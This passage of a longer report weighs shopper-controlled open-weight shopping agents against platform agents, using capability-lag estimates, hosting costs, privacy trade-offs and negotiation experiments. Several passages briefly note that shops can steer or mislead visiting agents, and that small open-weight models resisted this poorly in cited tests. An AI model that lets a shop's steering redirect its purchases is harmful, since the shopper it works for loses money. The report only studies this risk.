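US law may give customers more protection than these terms do. Consumer Reports distinguishes an agent that simply uses its owner's logins from one that an organisation runs on a customer's behalf. In the second case, the organisation could count as the customer's legal agent and owe a duty to act with reasonable care and competence. Ordering wired headphones for someone who asked for wireless ones might breach that duty. This argument applies whether or not the model's weights are open.

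The claim that someone takes responsibility for losses is therefore weaker than the claim that someone can prevent them. A platform could change this by promising to refund customers for its agent's mistakes. A small firm that hosts an open-weight model could make the same promise, but a large company could more easily afford to keep it after an error that affected thousands of customers.

### Whom do the safeguards protect?

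A platform's safeguards also protect the platform. Goodwin advises agent providers and shops to build "a defensible authorization chain", including a record of what the consumer reviewed and when. Chargeflow tells shops that they can use such records to respond to a customer who denies authorising a purchase. For the $400 order, the fingerprint scan would be strong evidence against the shopper.

The same record could help a shopper whose agent ignored a limit, if the shopper could get a copy. A shopper who runs the agent at home already has the log. A shared record that neither the shopper nor the company could alter would be more useful in a dispute, because the bank would not have to trust either side's file.

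Convenience also affects how much protection a company offers. Goodwin notes that asking users to review a shop's terms before each purchase would reduce the risk of disputes but make the product less attractive. A company that earns money from completed purchases would have another reason to keep these reviews short.

Central monitoring also lets the company see what people buy. The company needs order data to notice that many customers have returned the same headphones. A platform could use this data to correct its agent's errors, but also to steer the same shoppers later. Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only GAAP tries to protect private data from the agent's provider.

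Meta's planned encrypted version of Muse would give shoppers more privacy but make it harder for Meta to spot wrong orders. Automatic checks could still run inside the encrypted virtual machine, as they can on a home computer. Shoppers could also learn from each other's mistakes by agreeing to share short error reports rather than their full purchase histories.

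## How far behind are open models?

A shopper who switches from a platform's agent to one built on an open-weight model may get a less capable model. A common measure of this difference is capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a score that a closed model reached first. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. But that model is far too large to run on a home computer, and the tests used to measure the lag have little to do with shopping.

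### How to calculate the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, the gap is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

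Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Its weights came out on November 4, which was 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. No open-weight model had scored higher by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If a new one appeared every 90 days, each 60 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 60 to 150 days between releases and average 105. A shopper using an open-weight model would therefore usually be further behind than the lag at release suggests.

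The lag also doesn't depend on how good the newest closed model is, because it is counted from the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score of 337. On December 3 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368, which is 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but its release did not change the lag. The lag at 368 can't be measured until an open-weight model reaches that score.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before December 3. A firm that didn't want to use a Chinese model would therefore have had to accept almost three more months of lag. The lag also varied among earlier open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

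Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Shoppers can't choose those private models, but a company could use one in its own shopping agent before offering it to other firms. The measured lag would not reflect that advantage.

### Why the estimates differ

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for understanding photos of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested hacking, and Mozilla calculated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

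| What the tests cover | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mixed skills | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mixed skills | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 2026, for a model from June | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
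| Photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimates differ partly because of their methods. Epoch AI's two figures for mixed skills are averages over several months, while Raschka's describes one model on one day. Small differences in scores can also shift a lag by months. In the data that Epoch AI published in May, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). A score 2 points lower, which is within Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6, could have made the model's lag up to three months longer.

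The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was only level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the same firm's Intelligence Index, it scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the Intelligence Index, which include scientific coding, office work and reading long documents, but none specifically about shopping.

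The lag tends to be longer on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on longer ones.

The lag also tends to be longer when the test questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and makers of open-weight models do so more. But to keep private questions secret, testers often run open-weight models on another company's servers, where software faults can lower the scores.

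Amazon (2026) reported a similar pattern when it released Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, whose data Amazon keeps out of training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 78.7%. However, the two tests differ in other ways besides whether they are public. Amazon also chose the private tasks, and its own model scored highest on them among the open-weight models.

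It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that open models matched the first closed model of each generation in half the time they had needed in the previous generation. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, however, rose from three months to four. SemiAnalysis compares open models only with the first closed model of each generation, while Epoch AI compares them with the best closed model as closed models improve.

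### Finding and opening the right page

To buy the headphones, an agent has to search the web, use shop websites, keep track of what the customer needs, read reviews and complete dozens of steps without a serious mistake. Open-weight models are further behind on some of these tasks than others.

Open models are not behind on web search. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists K3 at 91.2% and the next best model at 90.4%. Mozilla's September comparison also puts K3 ahead on this test, though Mozilla notes that the model makers produced most of the results it used. But Moonshot's own launch announcement, Kimi (2026), ranks K3 below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

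Operating a shop's ordinary pages is harder, and it matters because most of the agent orders Forter recorded in late November went through such pages. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen, K3 scored 84.8% and the best closed model 85.0%. On the newer and harder OSWorld 2.0, K3 scored 58.3% and the best closed model 66.1%. An open-weight agent might therefore find the right headphones as reliably as a closed one but fail more often at a complicated checkout.

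### Choosing the right product

Du, Li and Zhang (2026) tested the choice of product more directly in *EComAgentBench*, giving seven models 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews. The customer's request stated some requirements, a stored profile contained others, and the agent could discover the rest only by asking. For example, the headphone buyer's request might mention glasses, the profile might include the complaint about tight headbands, and the need for a long battery life might come up only if the agent asked.

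The agent had up to 100 steps to recommend one product. Its answer was correct if it named the intended product or another that met every requirement. The table shows results for five of the models, including the share of each kind of requirement that their recommendations met.

| Model | Weights | Released | Correct answers | Requirements in the request | Requirements in the profile | Requirements found by asking |
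|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 2026 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Open | 2025 | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

In these results, the lag for shopping was at least about two and a half months and probably no more than eight and a half. Opus 4.6, the earliest closed model in the test to reach K2.6's score, came out 74 days before K2.6. GPT-5 came out 256 days before K2.6 and scored lower. A narrower estimate would require scores for closed models released between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

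K2.6 met the requirements in the request about as well as Opus 4.6 did, but was almost 10 points behind on the requirements in the profile. Nearly all the models read the profile, so the difficulty was in using it. An open-weight agent might therefore find headphones that suit glasses, as requested, but fail to account for the tight headband mentioned in the profile. Moonshot and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the gap has probably changed.

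EComAgentBench gives agents product data directly, without the shops' web pages. Tests on live sites include the pages, but their scores are harder to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that an agent may fail on a live site because of its own mistake, or because the shop didn't allow an action or left out information. A low score could therefore have little to do with the model.

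### Long reviews and long tasks

Headphones can have thousands of reviews, so an agent may benefit from reading a lot of text at once. Mozilla reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 pages, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded 41% of the time. Kimi K3 might do better or worse than DeepSeek's model.

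Few purchases require so much reading, and finding the relevant reviews may be the bigger problem. On EComAgentBench, requirements that depended on reviews were the hardest, and the models met only 34% to 67% of them. Du and colleagues examined 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved some reviews, and those reviews contained the necessary evidence in only 28 cases. A harness with a better review search could therefore partly make up for a model's weakness with long texts.

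Small differences in reliability per step compound over many steps. K2.6 used 38 steps per task on average, and Opus 4.6 used 34. If one model got each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruined the purchase, the first would succeed 67% of the time over 40 steps and the second 45%.

Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months concerns this kind of reliability. It uses data from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

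Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks that take a person up to about eight hours, much longer than choosing headphones takes. But the measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, and a shopper would want an agent with a payment card to succeed much more often.

On very long tasks, a short lag can mean a very large difference in performance. In Amazon's private test of such tasks, the closed model Fable 5.2 succeeded 72.6% of the time, while the open-weight models Ergo and K3.1 Pro succeeded 20.5% and 13.1% of the time. Both open-weight models beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from April that was about half a year older and scored 7.3%. But closed models had improved so quickly that the open-weight models were still more than 50 points behind the leader. Furnishing a whole house might resemble these tasks, but buying headphones does not.

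Closed models also have an advantage in professional work, which may matter when a shopper wants to compare insurance policies or contracts. In Mozilla's comparison, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on GDPval-AA v2, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In December, on a different test of professional work that Amazon cites, K3.1 Pro was 125 points behind Opus 5.5 but 102 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

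### Where the model runs

All the scores for Kimi models come from computers that few shoppers could afford. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 44 times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte home graphics card.

K3.1 Pro is a further trained version of K3, according to Moonshot's website Kimi. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 104 billion of K3's parameters as active, meaning the model uses only that many for each piece of text. This makes it much faster than its size suggests. But it uses different parameters for different pieces of text, so the computers running it still have to hold all of them in memory. K3 needs at least eight servers with eight graphics processors each, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report.

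According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index in September. Limiting the choice to models that fit on one server lowered the best available score by 10 points, and limiting it to models that fit on a single graphics processor lowered it by 23. The choice of hardware therefore mattered more than the choice between open-weight and closed models.

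| Where the model runs | Capability lost | Cost | Who can see the shopper's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card at home | 23 index points, possibly more | The card and electricity | Nobody, apart from what the agent sends to shops and search engines |
| Rented private server | 10 index points | Rent, even when the server is idle | Possibly the server's owner as well |
| Commercial host | Little or none | A charge for each request | The host as well |

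### A graphics card at home

Running the model at home gives the shopper the most privacy, because the profile, the purchase history and the complaint about tight headbands can all stay on the shopper's computer. But Mozilla's figure of 23 points is for any single graphics processor, including data-centre processors, which often have more memory than home cards, so the loss at home could be larger.

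In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. Its May 2026 data suggest this was still roughly true. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, a size that fits on a good home card when compressed. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, which OpenAI's o3 had passed by April 2025, ten months earlier.

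Small models may be further behind on shopping, even when they are trained for the web. *MolmoWeb* (2026) describes an open agent with 8 billion parameters that works from screenshots of web pages. The agent matched o3, which was then about a year old, on a general browsing test, but scored 6 points below both o3 and GPT-5 on DeepShop, a shopping test that uses live online shops.

Small models also do worse than large open-weight ones when they have to search. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tests this with questions about Korea and allows ten searches for each. The large models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro answered about 30% correctly. Of two models that could fit on a home graphics card, Gemma 4 31B answered 23% correctly and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 12%.

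Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, tested how eight open-weight models with 20 to 35 billion parameters fail in a mock shop with 10,000 products, where another AI model played the customer. Some models did too little, some put unwanted products in the cart, some searched badly, and some claimed product features that the catalogue did not support. Two models were equally accurate about prices and stock, but one made unsupported feature claims about four times as often as the other. A household choosing a small model would therefore need to know more than its overall score.

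The weakness of small models is more serious when a shop tries to steer agents. In tests by Li and colleagues, even a harness designed to resist steering failed to protect Qwen3.5-27B. A shopper with a model of this size would have a private agent that no platform controlled, but shops could easily influence it.

### A rented private server

A firm that builds agents for shoppers could rent a server and run a larger model on it. The firm would control the software and the stored data, although the server's owner might be able to see that data unless encryption prevented it.

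Whether a firm would save money by renting its own processors to run K3, instead of paying a commercial host, depends on how busy it keeps them. If one graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, the 64 needed for K3 would cost $192 an hour. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3's BrowseComp run cost $2.03 per task, about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. At that price, $192 would pay for about 95 difficult searches from a commercial host. Renting would be cheaper only if the firm ran more searches than that every hour, day and night.

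Privacy can still make this worthwhile. Gupta (2026) writes in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept the higher cost of running Ergo on their own hardware to keep their data in house. A firm whose customers had left a platform because of surveillance might make the same choice.

Firms also need people to keep the servers working. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the difficulty of setting up and running them. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools.

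### A commercial host

A small firm can use the largest open-weight models through a commercial host, without renting or maintaining servers. It pays for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison describes as half the price of Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis lists a 90% discount on text that the model has recently processed.

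This discount matters because an agent rereads most of the conversation at every step. Suppose the agent reads 600,000 tokens over a whole purchase, 90% of them at the discounted price, and writes 15,000. The reading would cost about 23 cents and the writing 15 cents, for a total of 38 cents. That is little for $139 headphones but a lot for a $3 pack of batteries.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap agent. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens during the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. It also generates only 77 tokens a second, so 15,000 tokens would take more than three minutes. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's standard service for Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second. At that speed, 15,000 tokens would take less than 40 seconds.

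The host can read whatever the harness sends, just as the maker of a closed model can. A contract can forbid the host from storing the text, but Mozilla notes that closed providers include such terms and security certificates by default, while a firm using an open-weight model may have to arrange them. But open weights let the firm choose a host with no commercial interest in shopping and switch hosts without changing the model. The firm should test a new host before switching, because errors in a host's software can make the same model perform worse.

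Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, shows why the choice of host matters. The easiest way to use it is through Amazon's cloud, so a shopper trying to avoid Amazon's shop could end up sending requests to another part of the same company. Anyone may download Ergo and run it elsewhere, but Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and that it is unclear how easy Ergo will be to run on other computers at first.

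A shopper could also combine two models. A small one at home could keep the profile and check the final order, while a large hosted one searched for products and compared them. The host would then see a request for comfortable headphones under $150, but not the shopper's address or past purchases. The small model would have to decide which details to pass on, though, and small models are bad at using the details in a profile.

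## What does a weaker agent cost the shopper?

Using a model that is a few months behind may cost a shopper nothing or quite a lot, depending on the purchase. If four shops sell a pair of headphones for $139 and a fifth sells it for $129, an agent that reliably finds the $129 offer saves the shopper as much as a more capable one would. In bargaining, a more capable model can keep improving the result, because the price also depends on the seller's agent. An agent that used to bargain well may get worse deals as sellers adopt newer models.

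### Finding the lowest price

Current agents still perform some way below the ceiling. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in four mock electronics shops with 4,421 offers, allowing up to 50 steps per task. Its updated results compare OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the paper describes as open-weight. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed with its best setup.

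| Task | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Find every offer for a clearly specified product | 69% | 69% |
| Find the cheapest offer | 63% | 54% |
| Find products that fit a vague request | 64% | 44% |

The two models did equally well when the request was exact, but Qwen fell further behind as the request became vaguer. If each additional failure cost the shopper $10, using Qwen would cost them an average of 90 cents more per purchase when looking for the cheapest offer and $2 more when the request was vague. The true cost may be lower, because an agent failed a task if it missed a single correct offer or added a wrong one.

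The harness made a large difference. Qwen completed 52% of the exact searches at first, and 69% when Peeters and colleagues let it keep notes as it went from shop to shop. Keeping notes made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. A firm that replaced a closed model with an open-weight one without changing the harness could therefore blame the model for a problem with the harness.

How an agent reaches the shops also matters. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested four closed models, now outdated, in the same mock shops. Agents that clicked through ordinary web pages completed 57% of tasks at an average cost of $0.52. Agents that searched a prepared index of the shops' pages completed 68% at an average of $0.10. That 11-point gain is slightly larger than GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen in finding the cheapest offer.

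### What Project Deal measured

Most shops charge a fixed price, but people bargain over used goods, cars and building work. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $150 for used headphones and the owner would accept $110. Any price in between leaves both better off, and bargaining decides how they divide the $40 difference.

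Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a weaker agent. In December 2025, each of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and bargained in a Slack channel, and closed deals without checking with them first.

The company ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

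People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The participants apparently did not notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance with so few people.

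Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help either. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Sellers who asked for them got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, so the market was friendlier than most. Anthropic notes that the price estimates could also be too high if Opus agents were better at picking good opportunities. Both models were closed and made by Anthropic, so the experiment measured a capability gap, not the effect of open weights. An open-weight model close to Opus in bargaining skill would have cost its user much less than Haiku did.

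### Open-weight and closed models in the same market

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), included both kinds of model. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for one offer.

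The researchers valued an order at twice its average price if it met every requirement and at nothing otherwise, then subtracted what the customer paid. If a dinner with live music costs $20 on average, a customer who wanted one would gain $20 by buying it at that price, but lose $18 by paying $18 at a restaurant without music. Choosing the wrong business could therefore cost the customer far more than slightly overpaying at the right one.

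When the agents received the three best matches for each request, the small open-weight models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B did nearly as well as the closed ones. When the agents had to search for themselves, the open-weight models did noticeably worse overall, although GPT-OSS-20b still beat the closed GPT-4o in the restaurant market. The open-weight Qwen3-14B did badly in both cases. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

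The closed models had weaknesses too. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 44% with GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A harness that waited for several offers before letting the model choose might prevent some of that loss, whichever model it used.

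All the models tested in Magentic Marketplace are now outdated. Bansal and colleagues also ran the market separately with each model, so their results show how well each one served its customers but not which would get the better deal if they bargained with each other.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had open-weight and closed models bargain with each other. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

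The researchers used the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as their strong model. When it bought from a copy of itself, it got an average discount of 6.1% in the deals they compared. Three weaker buyers negotiated with the same seller, and the table converts their discounts into the price of an item listed at $100.

| Buyer | Weights | Average discount | Price paid for a $100 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 6.1% | $93.89 |
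| Qwen2.5-14B | Open | 5.1% | $94.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 3.1% | $96.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 3.0% | $97.01 |

The weaker buyers lost about $1 to $3 on a $100 item, much less than Project Deal would suggest. A shopper's choice of agent may affect the price less than the shop's choice does. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. Changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

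Some of the weaker models made the more basic mistake of exceeding the customer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. A fixed limit in the harness or on the payment card would stop such purchases. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets with the most and least bargaining. A shopper willing to pay $150 for headphones might do better by telling the agent the limit is $120, but could miss an acceptable deal at $130.

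All nine models are outdated. The weaker ones were also very small or very old, so today's best open-weight models might lose much less to the best closed ones.

### Does the more capable model always win?

Newer experiments complicate the answer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over wholesale contracts, which specify a quantity and a payment, so the results may not carry over to buying a single pair of headphones.

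The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the most capable never did. Once a model reliably avoids such contracts, further improvement brings smaller gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, with GPT-5.2 still selling, the buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. If the shopper and the owner of the used headphones had $40 to divide, the weaker model would cost the shopper about $1.

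When models from different companies bargained, the more capable one did not reliably gain more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the gain when it bought from other companies' best models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to them. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the result suggests that a shopper should test how well an agent bargains instead of relying on its general score.

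Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value to each side with every round, and these instructions explained most of the differences in how the agents divided the gain. The instructions changed what each side could expect from waiting, whereas asking for aggressive tactics in Project Deal changed only the agent's manner. A shopper who controls the harness could tell the agent that there is no hurry, although the best setting varied by model and role.

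Even a very capable agent can reveal, through the questions it asks, how much its customer would pay. Alavi and Nozari argue that the more faithfully an agent represents its customer, the more it reveals, so switching to a better model may not prevent this.

### Training an open-weight model to bargain

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it specifically to bargain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B, which fits on a good home graphics card when compressed, in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The model practised buying 802 real products from a seller running on the original version of the same model.

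The buyer's score for each deal was (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost). With a budget of $150 and a seller's cost of $110, a price of $110 would earn 1 point, $130 would earn 0.5 and $150 would earn nothing. A buyer that walked away also earned nothing, and one that offered more than its budget lost a point.

The model first learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers refused to deal. It then learned to concede, and later to open low again while keeping the seller talking. In a test with a $56 budget for a beauty product, the original model opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56. The retrained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

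Liu and colleagues compared it with other models on 128 products that it had not seen in training.

| Buyer | Weights | Score against the Qwen3-30B seller | Score against a GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, retrained | Open | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Closed | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | Open | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | Open | 0.01 | −0.27 |

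The last column is the fairer comparison, because the retrained model was trained against the Qwen seller. On the used headphones, scores of 0.41 and 0.18 would be worth about $16 and $7 to the shopper, counting failed negotiations as zero. But the retrained model reached a deal in only 75% of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller, while GPT-5.4 reached one in 91%. A shopper who wanted one particular pair might prefer the agent more likely to get it. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4.

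Training can also go wrong. Bergemann and colleagues first taught two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the better prices. The researchers blame their scoring of outcomes, which treated sensibly walking away the same as accepting a bad deal.

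Sellers can download the same models. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty. The buyers in the test were the closed models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are newer than the models in most of these experiments.

Each seller's score measured how good its deals were for it, with 1 as the best possible. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored 0.53 before training and 0.60 after. Claude and GPT scored 0.52 and 0.50 as sellers, so the open-weight model was about level with recent closed models at this task before training and ahead of them afterwards. But the training may not have taught it to bargain in general, because the trained model showed no clear improvement in used-car sales, which the researchers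 had left out of the training.

If many merchants train such sellers, a shopper's retrained agent will face tougher opponents than those in Liu and colleagues' tests. A shopper who keeps an untrained agent could then lose more than these experiments suggest.

### When is a weaker but loyal agent the better choice?

A shopper can compare a weaker agent that is loyal with a platform's more capable one by adding up what each costs per purchase. The loyal agent is the better choice when

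*S* > *C* + *H* + *R*

Here *S* is the average loss from steering by the platform's agent. *C* is the average loss from the loyal agent's weaker searching or bargaining, and *H* is what the shopper pays to run the loyal agent, assuming the platform's agent is free. *R* is the extra expected loss from attacks and errors, calculated as the extra chance of such a loss times its size.

The table applies this to two $100 purchases. **The figures are illustrations, not estimates.** The hosting cost is close to the cost per task that Steiner and colleagues measured on ordinary web pages. The $6 bargaining loss is between the $1 to $3 that weaker buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' tests and the $12 that Project Deal's percentage would imply.

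| Average cost per purchase | New headphones at a fixed price | Used headphones at a negotiable price |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (*S*) | 25% chance of losing $20 = $5.00 | 5% chance of losing $20 = $1.00 |
| Weaker capability (*C*) | 5% chance of losing $20 = $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Hosting (*H*) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Extra attacks and errors (*R*) | 0.5% chance of losing $100 = $0.50 | 1% chance of losing $100 = $1.00 |
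| *C* + *H* + *R* | $2.00 | $7.50 |
| Better choice | Loyal agent, by $3.00 | Platform's agent, by $6.50 |

For the new headphones, the platform's agent would become the better choice if the loyal agent's extra chance of losing the whole $100 rose from 0.5% to more than 3.5%. The same could happen if shops could easily mislead the loyal agent, which is the weaker of the two. The first row covers only steering by the company behind the platform's agent, but shops can steer visiting agents too, and small open-weight models were bad at resisting this in the tests by Li and colleagues. If this gave the loyal agent an extra 25% chance of losing $20, *C* would rise from $1 to $6, and the platform's agent would be the better choice.

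The price of the item matters because running the agent costs about the same for a cheap purchase as for an expensive one. With the same percentages and a $10 item, steering would cost the shopper 50 cents. The loyal agent would cost 65 cents, including 50 cents for hosting. Running the model at home could be much more expensive. A household that bought a $1,500 graphics card only for shopping and used it for 100 purchases would pay $15 per purchase, before electricity.

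A retrained model could reverse the result for the used headphones. If the loyal agent bargained $1 better than the platform's agent instead of $6 worse, its total cost would fall to 50 cents, half the loss from steering. A shopper could also use different agents for different purchases, such as a loyal one for fixed prices and a more capable one for haggling.

Shoppers can't easily estimate these figures from experience, because they often don't notice a worse deal or a biased recommendation. Most experiments on steering measure how often an agent picked a worse product, but not how much the mistake cost the shopper.

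If a comparison site gave both agents the same shopping list, the prices and quality of their purchases would reflect steering as well as capability, so the site would not need to measure the two separately. Attacks and serious errors would be harder to measure this way. If one purchase in 200 lost the shopper $100, a test of 50 purchases would miss the problem more than three quarters of the time.

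## Will shops accept an agent that the shopper controls?

The loyal agent's $3 advantage on new headphones depends on both agents being able to visit the same shops. If the best pair is on a site that blocks the loyal agent, its honesty and skill don't help the shopper. Suppose such a site has the best offer for two purchases in five, and missing that offer costs the shopper $10 on average. Exclusion would then cost the shopper an average of $4 per purchase, more than the $3 advantage.

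Amazon, the most important site in this respect, blocks outside agents, yet PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the latest AI-assisted purchases in its US data ended on Amazon's own website. Shoppers whose agents are blocked can still browse and buy on Amazon themselves, but they then have to do much of the comparing that the agent was supposed to do.

### How a shop recognises and admits an agent

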